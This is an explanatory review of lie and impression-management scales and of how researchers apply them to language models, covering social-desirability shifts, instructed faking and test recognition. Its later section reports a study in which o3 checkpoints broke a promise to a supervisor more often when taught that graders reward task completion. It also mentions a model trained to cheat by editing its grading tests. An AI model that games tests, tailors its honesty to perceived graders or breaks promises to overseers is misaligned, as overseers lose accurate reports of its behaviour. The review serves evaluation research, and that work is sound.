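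The excluded research matters because experiments with instructed faking show that many indicators respond to distortion, which correlations with a criterion cannot show. Defenders see no reason to discard that evidence just because it comes from a laboratory. Leising cites a 2013 study by Anderson, Sellbom and others as evidence that faking can also weaken the link between a questionnaire and its criterion. If distorted answers predict worse, and a scale detects some of the distortion, an examiner has good reason to be cautious about a flagged profile, even without a formula for correcting it.

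Rohling and colleagues considered the evidence strongest in clinical neuropsychology, where psychologists assess memory and other abilities after a suspected brain injury. *Performance Validity and Symptom Validity in Neuropsychological Assessment* (Larrabee, 2012) warns that failing to check validity can distort research findings and lead to wrong conclusions about how impaired a person is. For instance, if a study includes many people who deliberately fail a memory test because they are seeking compensation, their low scores can hide the real relationship between injury and memory.

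Neuropsychologists can also use checks that do not depend on self-description. In a common design, the examiner shows a person 50 pictures, then presents each one beside a new picture and asks which they saw before. Somebody with no memory of the pictures should get about 25 right by guessing, and has about a one in 300 chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low therefore suggests that the person recognized the pictures and chose the wrong ones on purpose.

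Other defenders questioned the statistical test. In *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*, Morey defends the indicators in the Personality Assessment Inventory, Morey's own clinical questionnaire. Morey argues that field studies are a limited way to detect moderators, but that they still show moderation for these indicators.

A field study can miss a useful validity scale if its sample is too small. Suppose a questionnaire correlates .40 with later behaviour among people who pass the scale and only .10 among the 30% who are flagged. A study of 100 people would detect this large difference as statistically significant only about 29% of the time, and a study would need about 365 people to detect it 80% of the time. A collection of small studies could therefore report mostly null results even if the scale worked as intended.

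McGrath, Kim and Hough defended their conclusions in a reply the same year, and Leising still considered the dispute unresolved in 2015. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Defenders of the indicators have good evidence that some of them detect distortion, above all when people feign impairment. This doesn't show that L, K or an impression management scale can identify people who falsely claim to behave well. In a test for feigned impairment, the examiner can check an answer because they know which of two pictures the person saw, but they usually have no record of how often that person loses their temper.

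## What language models score on lie and impression-management scales

Several research teams have given lie scales and impression-management scales to language models. Most of the models date from 2022 to 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so the scores don't describe current systems. The problems with interpreting the scores, such as indiscriminate agreement and unstable answers, are not specific to those models.

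### High scores on the Eysenck lie scale

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is ChatGPT?*, gave five models the revised Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which has 100 yes-or-no questions. Its lie scale has 21 of these, such as "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?" Each model took the questionnaire ten times, with the questions in a new order each time. For comparison, the researchers used published results from 902 people, mainly students and teachers. On the lie scale, the men averaged 7.1 (standard deviation 4.3) and the women averaged 6.9 (standard deviation 4.0).

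The models also took the BFI, which supplies three of the columns below.

| Respondent | Lie scale (0 to 21) | Agreeableness, BFI (1 to 5) | Conscientiousness, BFI (1 to 5) | Neuroticism, BFI (1 to 5) | Neuroticism, Eysenck (0 to 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 13.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, 2022) | 17.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 16.4 |
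| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4, safety training bypassed | 17.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| People | about 7 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 10.5 (men), 12.5 (women) |

GPT-4's average of 18.0 corresponds to a T score of about 75 on the men's norms and 78 on the women's. Huang and colleagues explain that the items describe improper but common conduct, and that models that tend towards positive answers deny it. They call the result a "hypocritical" disposition. That description assumes the denials are false, but a model has had no chance to commit many of these faults.

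The two GPT-4 rows are the most useful for judging the scale as a detector. GPT-4's self-description was much less flattering when its safety training was bypassed. Agreeableness fell by 1.3 human standard deviations and conscientiousness by 1.1, both to near the human averages. On a separate nine-point measure of psychopathy, its score rose from 1.2 to 4.7, well above the human average of 2.5. But the lie score fell by only half a point, about a tenth of a human standard deviation.

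GPT-4's lie score was almost the same when its profile was nearly ideal as when it was fairly ordinary. If the lie scale had detected whatever made the usual profile so favourable, the score should have dropped with the profile. The bypassed model's answers indicated unusual callousness but still no petty faults, a strange combination for a person trying to make a good impression. More random answering is not a good explanation either, because it would have pulled the lie score towards 10.5 as well as pulling the trait scores towards the middle of the scale.

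The comparison is less precise than the averages make it look. GPT-4's lie scores varied so much between runs that the true score could have fallen by up to about 4.5 points, roughly one human standard deviation. The human figures also come from different groups, since the BFI norms describe young people in China. Bypassing safety training also differs from undoing training on questionnaire answers. The result is evidence that the lie scale doesn't track how flattering a trait profile is, but it doesn't test whether the scale could distinguish a model like copy A, whose answers and behaviour both improved, from one like copy B, whose answers alone improved.

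Huang and colleagues also assigned roles to GPT-3.5. Its lie score was 17.6 as a hero, 13.2 as an ordinary person, 2.5 as a liar and 1.5 as a psychopath. The liar scored low because a character known for lying admits to it. When the researchers gave each role other tasks, the liar chose fewer correct answers on a test of common misconceptions, and both the liar and the psychopath produced more harmful text. Low lie scores went with worse conduct in this experiment, whereas testers usually treat high scores as the warning. This is unsurprising, because the roles themselves called for both the bad conduct and the admissions.

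### Why GPT-3.5 scored lower

Without an assigned role, GPT-3.5 scored 9.6, only slightly above the human average. This does not necessarily mean that it was more candid than GPT-4, because its neuroticism score was almost two standard deviations above the human average on the Eysenck questionnaire but more than one standard deviation below it on the BFI.

A tendency to answer "yes" would explain much of this contradiction. On the Eysenck questionnaire, "yes" is the neurotic answer to the neuroticism items, and "no" is the virtuous answer to most of the lie items. A respondent who tends to answer "yes" therefore looks both neurotic and candid. The BFI's neuroticism items are worded in both directions, so the tendency partly cancels out.

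A tendency to agree with items cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 scored only 5.0 out of 32 on psychoticism, the Eysenck measure of callousness and tough-mindedness, which is lower than a respondent who agreed with everything would have scored. Text-davinci-003 also had contradictory neuroticism scores, yet it scored 17.8 on the lie scale. Counting each model's "yes" answers would help test this explanation.

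*Assessing the nature of large language models* (Speed, 2023) describes a test of GPT-3.5 in June 2023, in which a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories typed the MMPI-2 into ChatGPT item by item. GPT-3.5 answered "true" to 77% of the statements. Its T score on TRIN, the scale for indiscriminate "true" or "false" answers, was 120, above the limit of 80. Its scores on L, K and S were the lowest possible, so it must have answered "true" to all 15 statements on L, each of which admits a common fault.

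Speed interpreted the clinical scales anyway and found signs of severe mental illness, including a T score of 96 on schizophrenia. Speed argued that GPT-3.5's normal VRIN score showed it had not answered at random. But a respondent can agree with far too many statements without contradicting themselves often enough to raise VRIN. An examiner following the usual sequence would have stopped at TRIN and drawn no conclusion from the low L score or the high clinical scores.

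### Seven models on an impression-management index

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models the Bidimensional Impression Management Index, which has ten agentic and ten communal items, each rated from 1 to 7. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the other six models in June 2024. Each model answered twice, five days apart.

Bodroža and colleagues took their human norms from people who had been told to answer honestly. These people averaged 3.41 on the agentic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.86, and 3.50 on the communal scale, with a standard deviation of 1.06. The researchers counted a model as different from people if its average was more than one standard deviation from the human mean, so a high score had to exceed 4.27 on the agentic scale or 4.56 on the communal one.

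They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which compares the ratings of each item in the two sittings. It is 1 if the ratings are identical and about 0 if they are no more alike than unrelated ratings. They interpreted a score only if the correlation was at least .50 and its confidence interval excluded zero. The table gives the version of the correlation that applies to the average of both sittings, with high scores in bold.

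| Model | Agentic score | Agentic repeatability | Communal score | Communal repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.25 | .98 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.05 | .79 | 3.60 | .74 (interval includes zero) |
| GPT-4 | 3.75 | .87 | 3.80 | .78 |
| GPT-4o | **4.45** | .89 | 4.40 | .79 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | .89 | 3.25 | .67 (interval includes zero) |
| Llama 3 | **4.60** | .99 | **5.25** | .99 |
| Mixtral | 3.70 | .80 | 4.10 | .10 (interval includes zero) |

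Only GPT-4o and Llama 3 exceeded the limit, GPT-4o on the agentic scale and Llama 3 on both. Their three high scores are equivalent to T scores of 62 to 67, which are not extreme. If the human scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people would exceed the limit on each scale. Seven ordinary people would therefore produce about two high scores out of 14, compared with three for the seven models.

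These results are very different from GPT-4's extreme score on the Eysenck lie scale, probably in part because the prompts differed. Huang and colleagues addressed each model as a helpful assistant, but Bodroža and colleagues told the models to pretend to be human and, if a model resisted, asked it to play along for the sake of the game. A model that imitates an ordinary person well should admit to an ordinary number of faults, so an average score may reflect good imitation and be weak evidence of how the same model describes itself as an assistant. The two teams also used different scales, which may explain some of the difference.

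Bodroža and colleagues argued that response bias was weak because the communal scores were mostly average, and that the models' high scores on prosocial traits could therefore be considered true. But three of the seven communal scores failed the researchers' own repeatability test, and the instruction to pretend also affected the trait questionnaires.

The one-standard-deviation rule can also classify nearly identical scores differently. The limit for high agreeableness was 4.32, so GPT-4o counted as average with 4.30 and Llama 3 counted as high with 4.33. The two models were almost as close on honesty-humility, at 4.54 and 4.57. The researchers suggested that Meta may have tuned Llama 3 to be socially desirable, because its impression-management scores were also high. By that reasoning, nearly the same trait scores would be credible from GPT-4o but doubtful from Llama 3. This distinction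 would be useful if Llama 3's conduct matched its answers less well than GPT-4o's did, but the study did not measure conduct.

### A lie-scale flag without high self-esteem

The Coopersmith Self-Esteem Inventory includes an eight-item lie scale. Anyone who claims three or more of the virtues it lists is supposed to retake the test and answer more honestly. Speed gave the inventory to GPT-3.5 several times in June and July 2023, and the model reached that threshold twice, claiming four virtues on June 9 and three on July 10.

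GPT-3.5's self-esteem score was near the top of the average range on June 9, by far the model's best result. On July 10 it was low, in the middle of the model's own results. Speed suggests that the flagged answering style could explain the high score on June 9, but if these flags marked inflated answers, self-esteem should have been high on July 10 too.

GPT-3.5 also took the BIDR in these sessions. Its impression management score was highest on July 10 and not especially high on June 9, when it made the most claims on the Coopersmith lie scale and gave its most favourable Big Five profile. The two scales should detect the same kind of answering, but they peaked in different sessions. GPT-3.5 made no false claims either time it took a third measure, a questionnaire that tests whether people claim to know invented terms.

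Speed also tested Samson, a chatbot based on a version of GPT-3.5 without the usual safety constraints. Samson scored 0 for impression management and very high for narcissism and psychopathy. We would expect these scores if safety training produced the flattering answers on both kinds of scale. But that explanation conflicts with the result for GPT-4, whose lie score hardly changed when its safety training was bypassed.

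These results come from a handful of sessions, and a few different answers could change any of them. The models also had to pretend, as in the study by Bodroža and colleagues. GPT-3.5 sometimes said it had created a persona with positive human traits, so the lie scale may have measured the persona's virtues.

### L and K in more recent models

Many newer studies omit validity scales. The seven questionnaires in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* cover personality, morality and sadistic impulses, but none is a lie scale. *The Personality Trap* uses a short Eysenck form with six lie items, so changing one answer shifts the lie score by a sixth of its range.

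The largest set of L and K scores comes from *MindShift* by Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025). They adapted the MMPI-2 for open models, including two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. Each model answered as 100 fictional people. The prompts described each person's job and hobbies in a few sentences. The model received one statement at a time and marked it true or false of that person.

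Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated T scores from the answers of 41 models rather than from human norms, because models and people differ too much in their average scores. Some of the answers were given under prompts that added psychological symptoms or their opposites, so a T score of 50 is the average for models playing these characters. LLaMA-2 7B Chat had T scores of 67 on L and 64 on K, so it denied more faults than most models did. These norms cannot show whether it denied more than people do.

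LLaMA-2 7B Chat also had some of the lowest scores for undesirable traits, including 36 for antisocial practices and 35 for cynicism. Across the 25 models with published scores, L scores correlate −.81 with scores for antisocial practices. In people, either defensiveness or better conduct could explain a correlation like this.

A third explanation is that models tend to agree with items regardless of content. Nearly all the antisocial items earn a point for "true", so a model that tends to agree will have a high antisocial score and a low L score. Most items on the Health Concerns scale earn a point for "false", so if agreement caused the pattern, that scale's correlation with L should be much weaker, and it is only −.13. This suggests that much of the link between L and low antisocial scores comes from how often a model answers "true", though the correlation could also be weaker because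 people find poor health less shameful than stealing.

This would also make L a poor basis for correcting the other scores. L and the antisocial scores correlate at −.81, so correcting for L by regression would remove about two-thirds of the variation in the antisocial scores, including part of any real differences between the characters.

Instruction tuning raised L in six of the nine models tested in both base and tuned versions, and lowered it in three. L rose by 16 points in Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5-72B and fell by 16 in Falcon 7B. Vasiliuk and colleagues judged the tuned Falcon model's profile invalid because the model had agreed with 96% of the statements, a pattern that TRIN detected. The model's low L score reflected a failure to respond to the content of the items.

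The consistency scales worked better. When a model's VRIN score was above 80, the limit used for people, its answers within each trait scale were also too inconsistent to trust. VRIN looks for contradictions between answers, so it requires no assumption about which faults the respondent really has.

Vasiliuk and colleagues also compared K scores with the models' behavior on other tasks. Models with higher K scores wrote longer answers to two sets of reasoning questions, with correlations of .74 and .81. Within the Mistral family, K correlated −.89 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. This result is limited evidence that defensive models are less truthful, because TruthfulQA covers facts about the world, not claims a model makes about itself. Models from one family also share much of their training, so they provide less independent evidence than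 their number suggests.

### Missing answers and unstable scores

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) also included the Eysenck questionnaire in *AIPsychoBench*. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 777 questions in eight languages. The only Eysenck result they single out is that extraversion was higher in Russian than in English, by 8.2% of the maximum score. They report no lie-scale results.

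When Xie and colleagues presented the questions without assigning the models a role, the models gave usable answers to only 70% of them on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about half. Refusals are a serious problem for a scale that counts denials, because unanswered items lower the score. A model that denied every fault but answered only 70% of the items would score about 15 on the Eysenck lie scale instead of 21. The MMPI's limit of 30 unanswered items is about 5% of the total.

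Asking the models to answer as someone taking a psychological test raised the rate of usable answers to 90%. This changed the trait scores only slightly on average, but it again raises the question of whether the answers describe the model or the test-taker it was asked to play. Scores also varied by language. On 43 of the 112 subscales, the average score in at least one other language differed from the English average by 5% or more of the maximum score.

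Even in one language, reordering the questions can by itself cause large shifts in trait scores. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues found this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, which collected more than two million answers from 25 open models. Models with over 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales, more than 40% of the spread in agreeableness among the people in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. Scores sometimes became less stable when a model reasoned first or when its earlier answers were kept in the conversation.

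GPT-4's scores on the Eysenck lie scale varied widely between runs, a problem similar to the one Tosato and colleagues found with trait questionnaires. Its ten scores had a standard deviation of 4.4, about the same as the spread among hundreds of different people, even though Huang and colleagues had chosen settings that minimize randomness. The maximum score is 21, so an average of 18.0 with that much variation means that at least one run scored 12 or lower. A score of 12 is about one standard deviation above the human average, while 21 is more than three above it. An examiner with only one answer sheet could have judged GPT-4 either mildly or extremely self-flattering, depending on the order of the questions.

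## Experiments that change the model's instructions or its reason to look good

A model can score high on a lie scale because it inflates its answers, because it has never had the chance to commit the faults the items describe, or because it tends to answer "no". Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by giving one model the same items under two conditions, only one of which gives it a reason to look good. The model's past conduct is the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain a difference between the scores.

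### Why a shift is stronger evidence than a high score

Suppose, with invented figures, that two models both average 4.4 out of 5 on agreeableness when the prompt announces a personality test. Without the announcement, the first model still averages 4.4, but the second averages 3.6. The announcement did not make the second model kinder, so 0.8 points of its score depend on the test conditions. A researcher who ran only the announced test would not see this difference between the models.

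Each condition needs many runs, because GPT-4's lie scores varied widely even when only the order of the questions changed. The conditions should also differ in little besides the model's reason to look good. Even then, a shift in scores does not show which score better matches the model's conduct. The second model's treatment of users might match its score of 4.4 or its score of 3.6.

### Showing more of the questionnaire at once

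Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many questionnaire items a model saw at once, without asking it to make a good impression. Eight models answered 100 IPIP items about the Big Five in batches of 1 to 20, with a new conversation for each batch. A batch of 20 items is easier to recognize as a personality test than a single item. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on a five-point scale over 30 runs.

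| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five traits moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. That shift would take an average person to about the 88th percentile.

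Salecha and colleagues compared batches of 1 and 10 questions in all eight models. The average shift was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.48 for GPT-3.5. It was below 0.4 for text-davinci-002, PaLM 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2. Larger and newer models generally shifted more, though developers have since replaced all eight.

The researchers tested whether the models could recognize the questionnaire by showing them a few randomly chosen items and asking for the source. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45% of the time. The two models that shifted most were among those that recognized the survey best, but better recognition didn't always go with a larger shift. Claude 3 recognized the survey about twice as often as GPT-3.5, yet one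 Claude 3 model shifted by 0.62, more than GPT-3.5, and the other by 0.29, less than GPT-3.5. Also, a model that can identify a questionnaire when asked may not recognize it while answering.

In a second, more direct test of recognition, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and then gave it one item at a time. Its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five items together without being told. Prompt length therefore cannot fully explain the shift.

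In the Stanford HAI interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggests that the models learned this behaviour from their training data and from training on human preferences. As far as Eichstaedt knows, nobody taught them how to answer a personality survey. Eichstaedt also says that effects this large never occur in humans, but people told to underreport symptoms on the MMPI-2 shift about as far. The models had received no such instruction.

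### Agreement, order and neutral answers

Since many models agree with items regardless of content, Salecha and colleagues checked whether this tendency could produce the shift. They wrote one version of the questionnaire in which every item was reverse-scored, using negations, and another in which none was. GPT-4 shifted by 0.54 human standard deviations on the fully reversed version and by 1.15 on the version without reversed items. If the shift were only a growing tendency to agree, scores on the desirable traits should have fallen on the reversed version, but the shift kept its direction and was about half as large.

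Averaging the shifts from the two versions, 0.54 and 1.15, may not give a sound estimate of the part due to desirability. The average is about 0.85, but the standard questionnaire mixes both kinds of item, so its shift should then have fallen between those two figures, and it was 1.22. The negated wording probably had its own effect, perhaps because the rewritten statements were harder to interpret or sounded less like a familiar test.

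The other controls had little effect on the shift. It was similar whether the researchers shuffled all the items, shuffled them within each trait or kept the original order. It also appeared when they paraphrased the items, which makes it unlikely that the models were only recalling memorized ones. The shift appeared at every level of output randomness they tried.

These controls do not show that the one-item answers were candid. GPT-4's five trait scores were on average 0.27 points from the midpoint of 3 when it answered one item at a time, and 1.08 points away when it answered 20 at a time. On a questionnaire with balanced items, a model that gives every item the neutral rating scores 3 on every trait. GPT-4 may therefore have moved from almost no profile to a pleasant one, rather than from an honest profile to a flattering one. Telling it that it was taking a personality test could have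 had the same effect, by prompting it to answer as someone with a personality. Its scores depend on the context either way, but only a shift from an honest profile to a flattering one would resemble impression management.

### Health questionnaires

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) shows why more desirable answers are not always less accurate. In April 2025, O'Malley asked four OpenAI models to imagine being a random member of the public and complete four questionnaires that screen for anxiety, depression, hazardous drinking and an unhealthy lifestyle. The models saw either one item per conversation or the whole questionnaire, and completed each version 100 times. Each cell in the table gives the average score for isolated items, followed by the average for the whole questionnaire.

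| Respondent | Anxiety (0 to 21) | Depression (0 to 27) | Drinking (higher is worse) | Lifestyle (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 → 7.7 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 2.5 → 5.2 | 61.6 → 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 → 7.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 64.4 → 72.6 |
| o1-mini | 14.1 → 8.5 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 60.9 → 72.8 |
| o1 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 59.6 → 70.8 |
| People | about 3 | about 3 | 3.8 | 73.9 |

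In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the models gave significantly healthier answers when they saw the whole questionnaire. Both exceptions concerned drinking. GPT-4o's change was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking, the opposite of what impression management would produce.

In all 14 cases the healthier score was also closer to the human average. Most people do not have moderate to severe anxiety, so the isolated items gave a poor picture of the random member of the public the models were supposed to imagine. O'Malley warns against formal comparisons with the human figures, which come from particular populations, but an anxiety score of 13 or more is far from an average of 3. An examiner who treated the isolated answers as the honest baseline would have adjusted the healthier scores away from the human average.

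O'Malley considers explanations other than a response to being evaluated. A full clinical questionnaire may make a model answer more formally, and a mixture of positive and negative items may pull answers towards the middle. When asked about anxiety and depression in isolation, the models answered at or above the middle of the scale, so some of those answers may have been default choices. The drinking scores do not fit that explanation, because the GPT-4o models started near the bottom of the scale. O'Malley proposes a better test that would surround each item with neutral filler, so that the prompt's length stays the same and only its apparent purpose changes.

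The size of the effect depends heavily on which standard deviation is used. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score fell by 8.15 points, which is 8.6 standard deviations across its own runs but only 2.4 standard deviations across people.

### Confidential and public answers

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) instead varied the audience, telling a model either that its answer would remain confidential or that it would be public and traceable to the model. The model then rated on a seven-point scale whether a statement from the Marlowe–Crowne scale was true of it. Because it uses these statements, this test is also the closest to a traditional validity scale.

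Malberg and colleagues used only 16 of the 33 items on the Marlowe–Crowne scale. They dropped the items about emotions, thoughts or interactions in the real world, which they judged inapplicable to language models. This avoids a problem with the Eysenck lie scale, on which a model can earn points by truthfully denying faults it could never have committed. But the shortened scale has no human norms, and the selection depends on the researchers' view of what a model can do.

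For most of their tests, the researchers calculated bias from the two answers, a₁ and a₂, as:

bias = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here k is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the answer options. For the Marlowe–Crowne items, a positive score means the model gave the more virtuous answer in public. Because the formula divides by the larger answer, a change from 2 to 1 counts as 0.50 and a change from 7 to 6 as 0.14. An average bias therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of points on the rating scale.

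Twenty models averaged 0.07 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1. Scores ranged from −0.02 for the smallest Llama 3.2 to 0.19 for Llama 3.1 70B, and GPT-4o scored 0.09. A program that chose answers at random scored 0.03. Any effect of the audience was therefore small, especially compared with the shifts Salecha and colleagues found.

This doesn't establish that the models were candid. A model scores 0 whether it claims every virtue in both conditions or admits every fault in both. The promise of confidentiality may also have had little effect, since the model can't check who will read its answer. Or a model may have learned to give every audience the same answer.

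### Instructions to fake

Okada and colleagues repeated the human fake-good experiment with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They created 50 fictional personas, each with known positions on the Big Five traits, drawn at random using the correlations between traits found in humans. They turned these positions into descriptions by putting phrases such as "extremely" or "a bit" before each adjective. Each model played every persona twice on each version of the questionnaire, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make a really good impression.

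The researchers calculated a paired effect size from each persona's change between the honest and the fake-good score:

d_z = mean change / standard deviation of the changes

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive value always means a shift towards the desirable end.

The models answered the same 60 statements in two formats. In the first, they rated each statement from 1 to 7. In the second, they saw the statements in 30 pairs and indicated on a seven-point scale which was more accurate and by how much. The statements in each pair measured different traits but were almost equally desirable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the desirability of 98 statements on a nine-point scale, and a program then searched for the set of pairs with the smallest maximum gap in desirability while keeping the traits balanced. The largest gap in the final set was 0.18 points and the average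 was 0.03.

Nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons for each format. All 45 showed a significant shift towards desirability on the rating scales, but only 4 did with the matched pairs, which offer no obviously better choice.

The contrast is large, but the 41 of 45 comparisons that were not significant could still include some faking, because with 50 personas and a strict correction for multiple tests, a shift needs a paired effect size of about 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues recommend caution above 0.2. Some models still shifted noticeably with the matched pairs, and larger models were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones.

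Resistance to faking is useful only if the scores still describe the personas, because a questionnaire that gave everyone the same score would also resist faking. The researchers correlated the estimated traits with those they had assigned. Under honest instructions, the rating scales often recovered the personas better than the matched pairs did. Most correlations for the matched pairs still reached .50, which the researchers consider acceptable, but at .50 the scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the assigned traits. The matched pairs may have done worse partly because 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Okada and colleagues recommend rating scales for recovering a persona under honest conditions, and matched pairs when a model may have a reason to look good.

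### Comparing the models with people

Okada and colleagues describe the shifts on the rating scales as comparable to those in a 2023 meta-analysis of human faking. This comparison is hard to judge because the paired effect size depends on how uniform the changes are as well as how large they are. Suppose one model raises every persona's agreeableness by about 0.5 standard deviations of the honest scores, and the changes have a standard deviation of only 0.1 on the same scale. Its paired effect size is 0.5/0.1, or 5. Another model gives every persona the same ideal score, three standard deviations above the honest average. Disagreeable personas then change far more than agreeable ones, so the changes vary as much as the honest scores did, and the paired effect size is only 3 even though this model fakes much more thoroughly.

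The human studies also used different questionnaires and scoring methods, and did not always control for desirability. Okada and colleagues therefore urge caution and call for a study that gives people and models the same matched test. Until then, researchers can use the human figures to show that people and models fake in the same direction when told to, but not to determine which group fakes more.

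### Personas and the default character

The shifts are also weak evidence about the character that a model displays by default. The model plays the same fictional person in both conditions, answering truthfully in the honest condition and trying to impress in the fake-good condition. A capable model should be able to do both, whatever its usual answers are. A kind and reliable assistant could show a large shift simply because it followed the instructions well.

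Okada and colleagues used personas because a default character has no known trait scores to check the questionnaire against. The study therefore tests the two formats well, but it is a poor test of whether a particular model's usual profile is inflated. The researchers suggest that the same method could measure a shift when the prompt only implies an evaluation. That would be closer to what an examiner wants to know, but it would still require a neutral condition, which the experiments with isolated items show is hard to find.

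### Changing what a model believes its graders want

Another weakness of explicit instructions is that a model may recognize them as part of a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from experiments in which the prompt stated what graders and users preferred. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap. Both gave the answer the researchers would have liked to see, but they did so to get a good result.

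The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore put the information into the model through training instead of the prompt. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This run had included no safety training. The researchers trained each checkpoint further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different authorities wanted. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

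Describing only the grader's preference had not worked in earlier trials. In one case, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership wanted the same style, and adopted it. The final experiments therefore always described two authorities with opposite preferences. One copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader wanted X and the other authority wanted the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse.

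The most relevant experiment tested honesty in two copies of the model. One copy learned that graders reward finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned that graders reward honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it, in about 300 attempts per condition.

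| Checkpoint | Taught that graders reward finishing the task | Taught that graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparison with the other copy shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on a belief about what graders reward. An observer who saw only the late checkpoint's 9% would have concluded that it usually keeps its promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

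The early checkpoint also shows why the researchers compared two trained copies. Both copies broke fewer promises than the untrained original, probably because all the training documents discussed honesty and so made it more salient. If the researchers had compared a trained copy with the original, they would have mistaken this side effect for a response to the grader. Comparing the two copies largely removes the side effect, which was present in both.

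Højmark and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and included users among the authorities. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. Later training changed the result comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership. The increase was clear on average but weak or uncertain on some tasks, and all the checkpoints came from a single training run.

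The method also worked on models whose training was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests that graded it. The grader's supposed preference changed this model's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model.

These results concern conduct, not self-description, and come from models without safety training, so they do not show that released models inflate their trait scores. But Højmark and colleagues suggest using the method for other dispositions that are hard to measure when a model recognizes the test. For a personality questionnaire, one copy of the model could learn that graders reward agreeable answers and another that graders reward blunt ones. A large difference between their scores would show that the answers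 depend on the reward the model expects. The method is hard to apply because each copy trains on about 20 million tokens, and an outside examiner often cannot train a company's model at all.

### When nothing shifts

All these experiments detect answers that depend on something the researcher can change. Training can remove that dependence without making the answers true. Suppose a developer trains copy B, the invented model that learned ideal questionnaire answers, on single items and whole questionnaires, with and without a promise of confidentiality. If the training rewards the same answers every time, copy B will score 46 out of 50 on agreeableness in every condition, and so will copy A, because its answers describe how it now behaves. A fake-good instruction would hardly help tell the copies apart, since neither score can rise by more than four points.

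Changing beliefs about graders might fail too. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act in ways that earn high reward without having any concept of reward. If copy B gives its answers out of habit, new information about graders may not change them. The researchers also had to revise their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so if a new model's answers don't shift, the training could simply have failed to instil the belief. Even if the two copies scored identically in every condition, they would still differ in how often they insult rude customers.

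## Checks of model self-reports against errors and behaviour

A lie scale cannot separate false claims of virtue from true ones, because psychologists have no record of which answers are true. Researchers who study language models can often do better by asking about things they can check. If a model stands by its answer to a quiz question, for example, they can use an answer key to check whether it was right to do so. They can also compare a model's questionnaire answers with its recorded behaviour in other tasks.

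### Indices based on known errors

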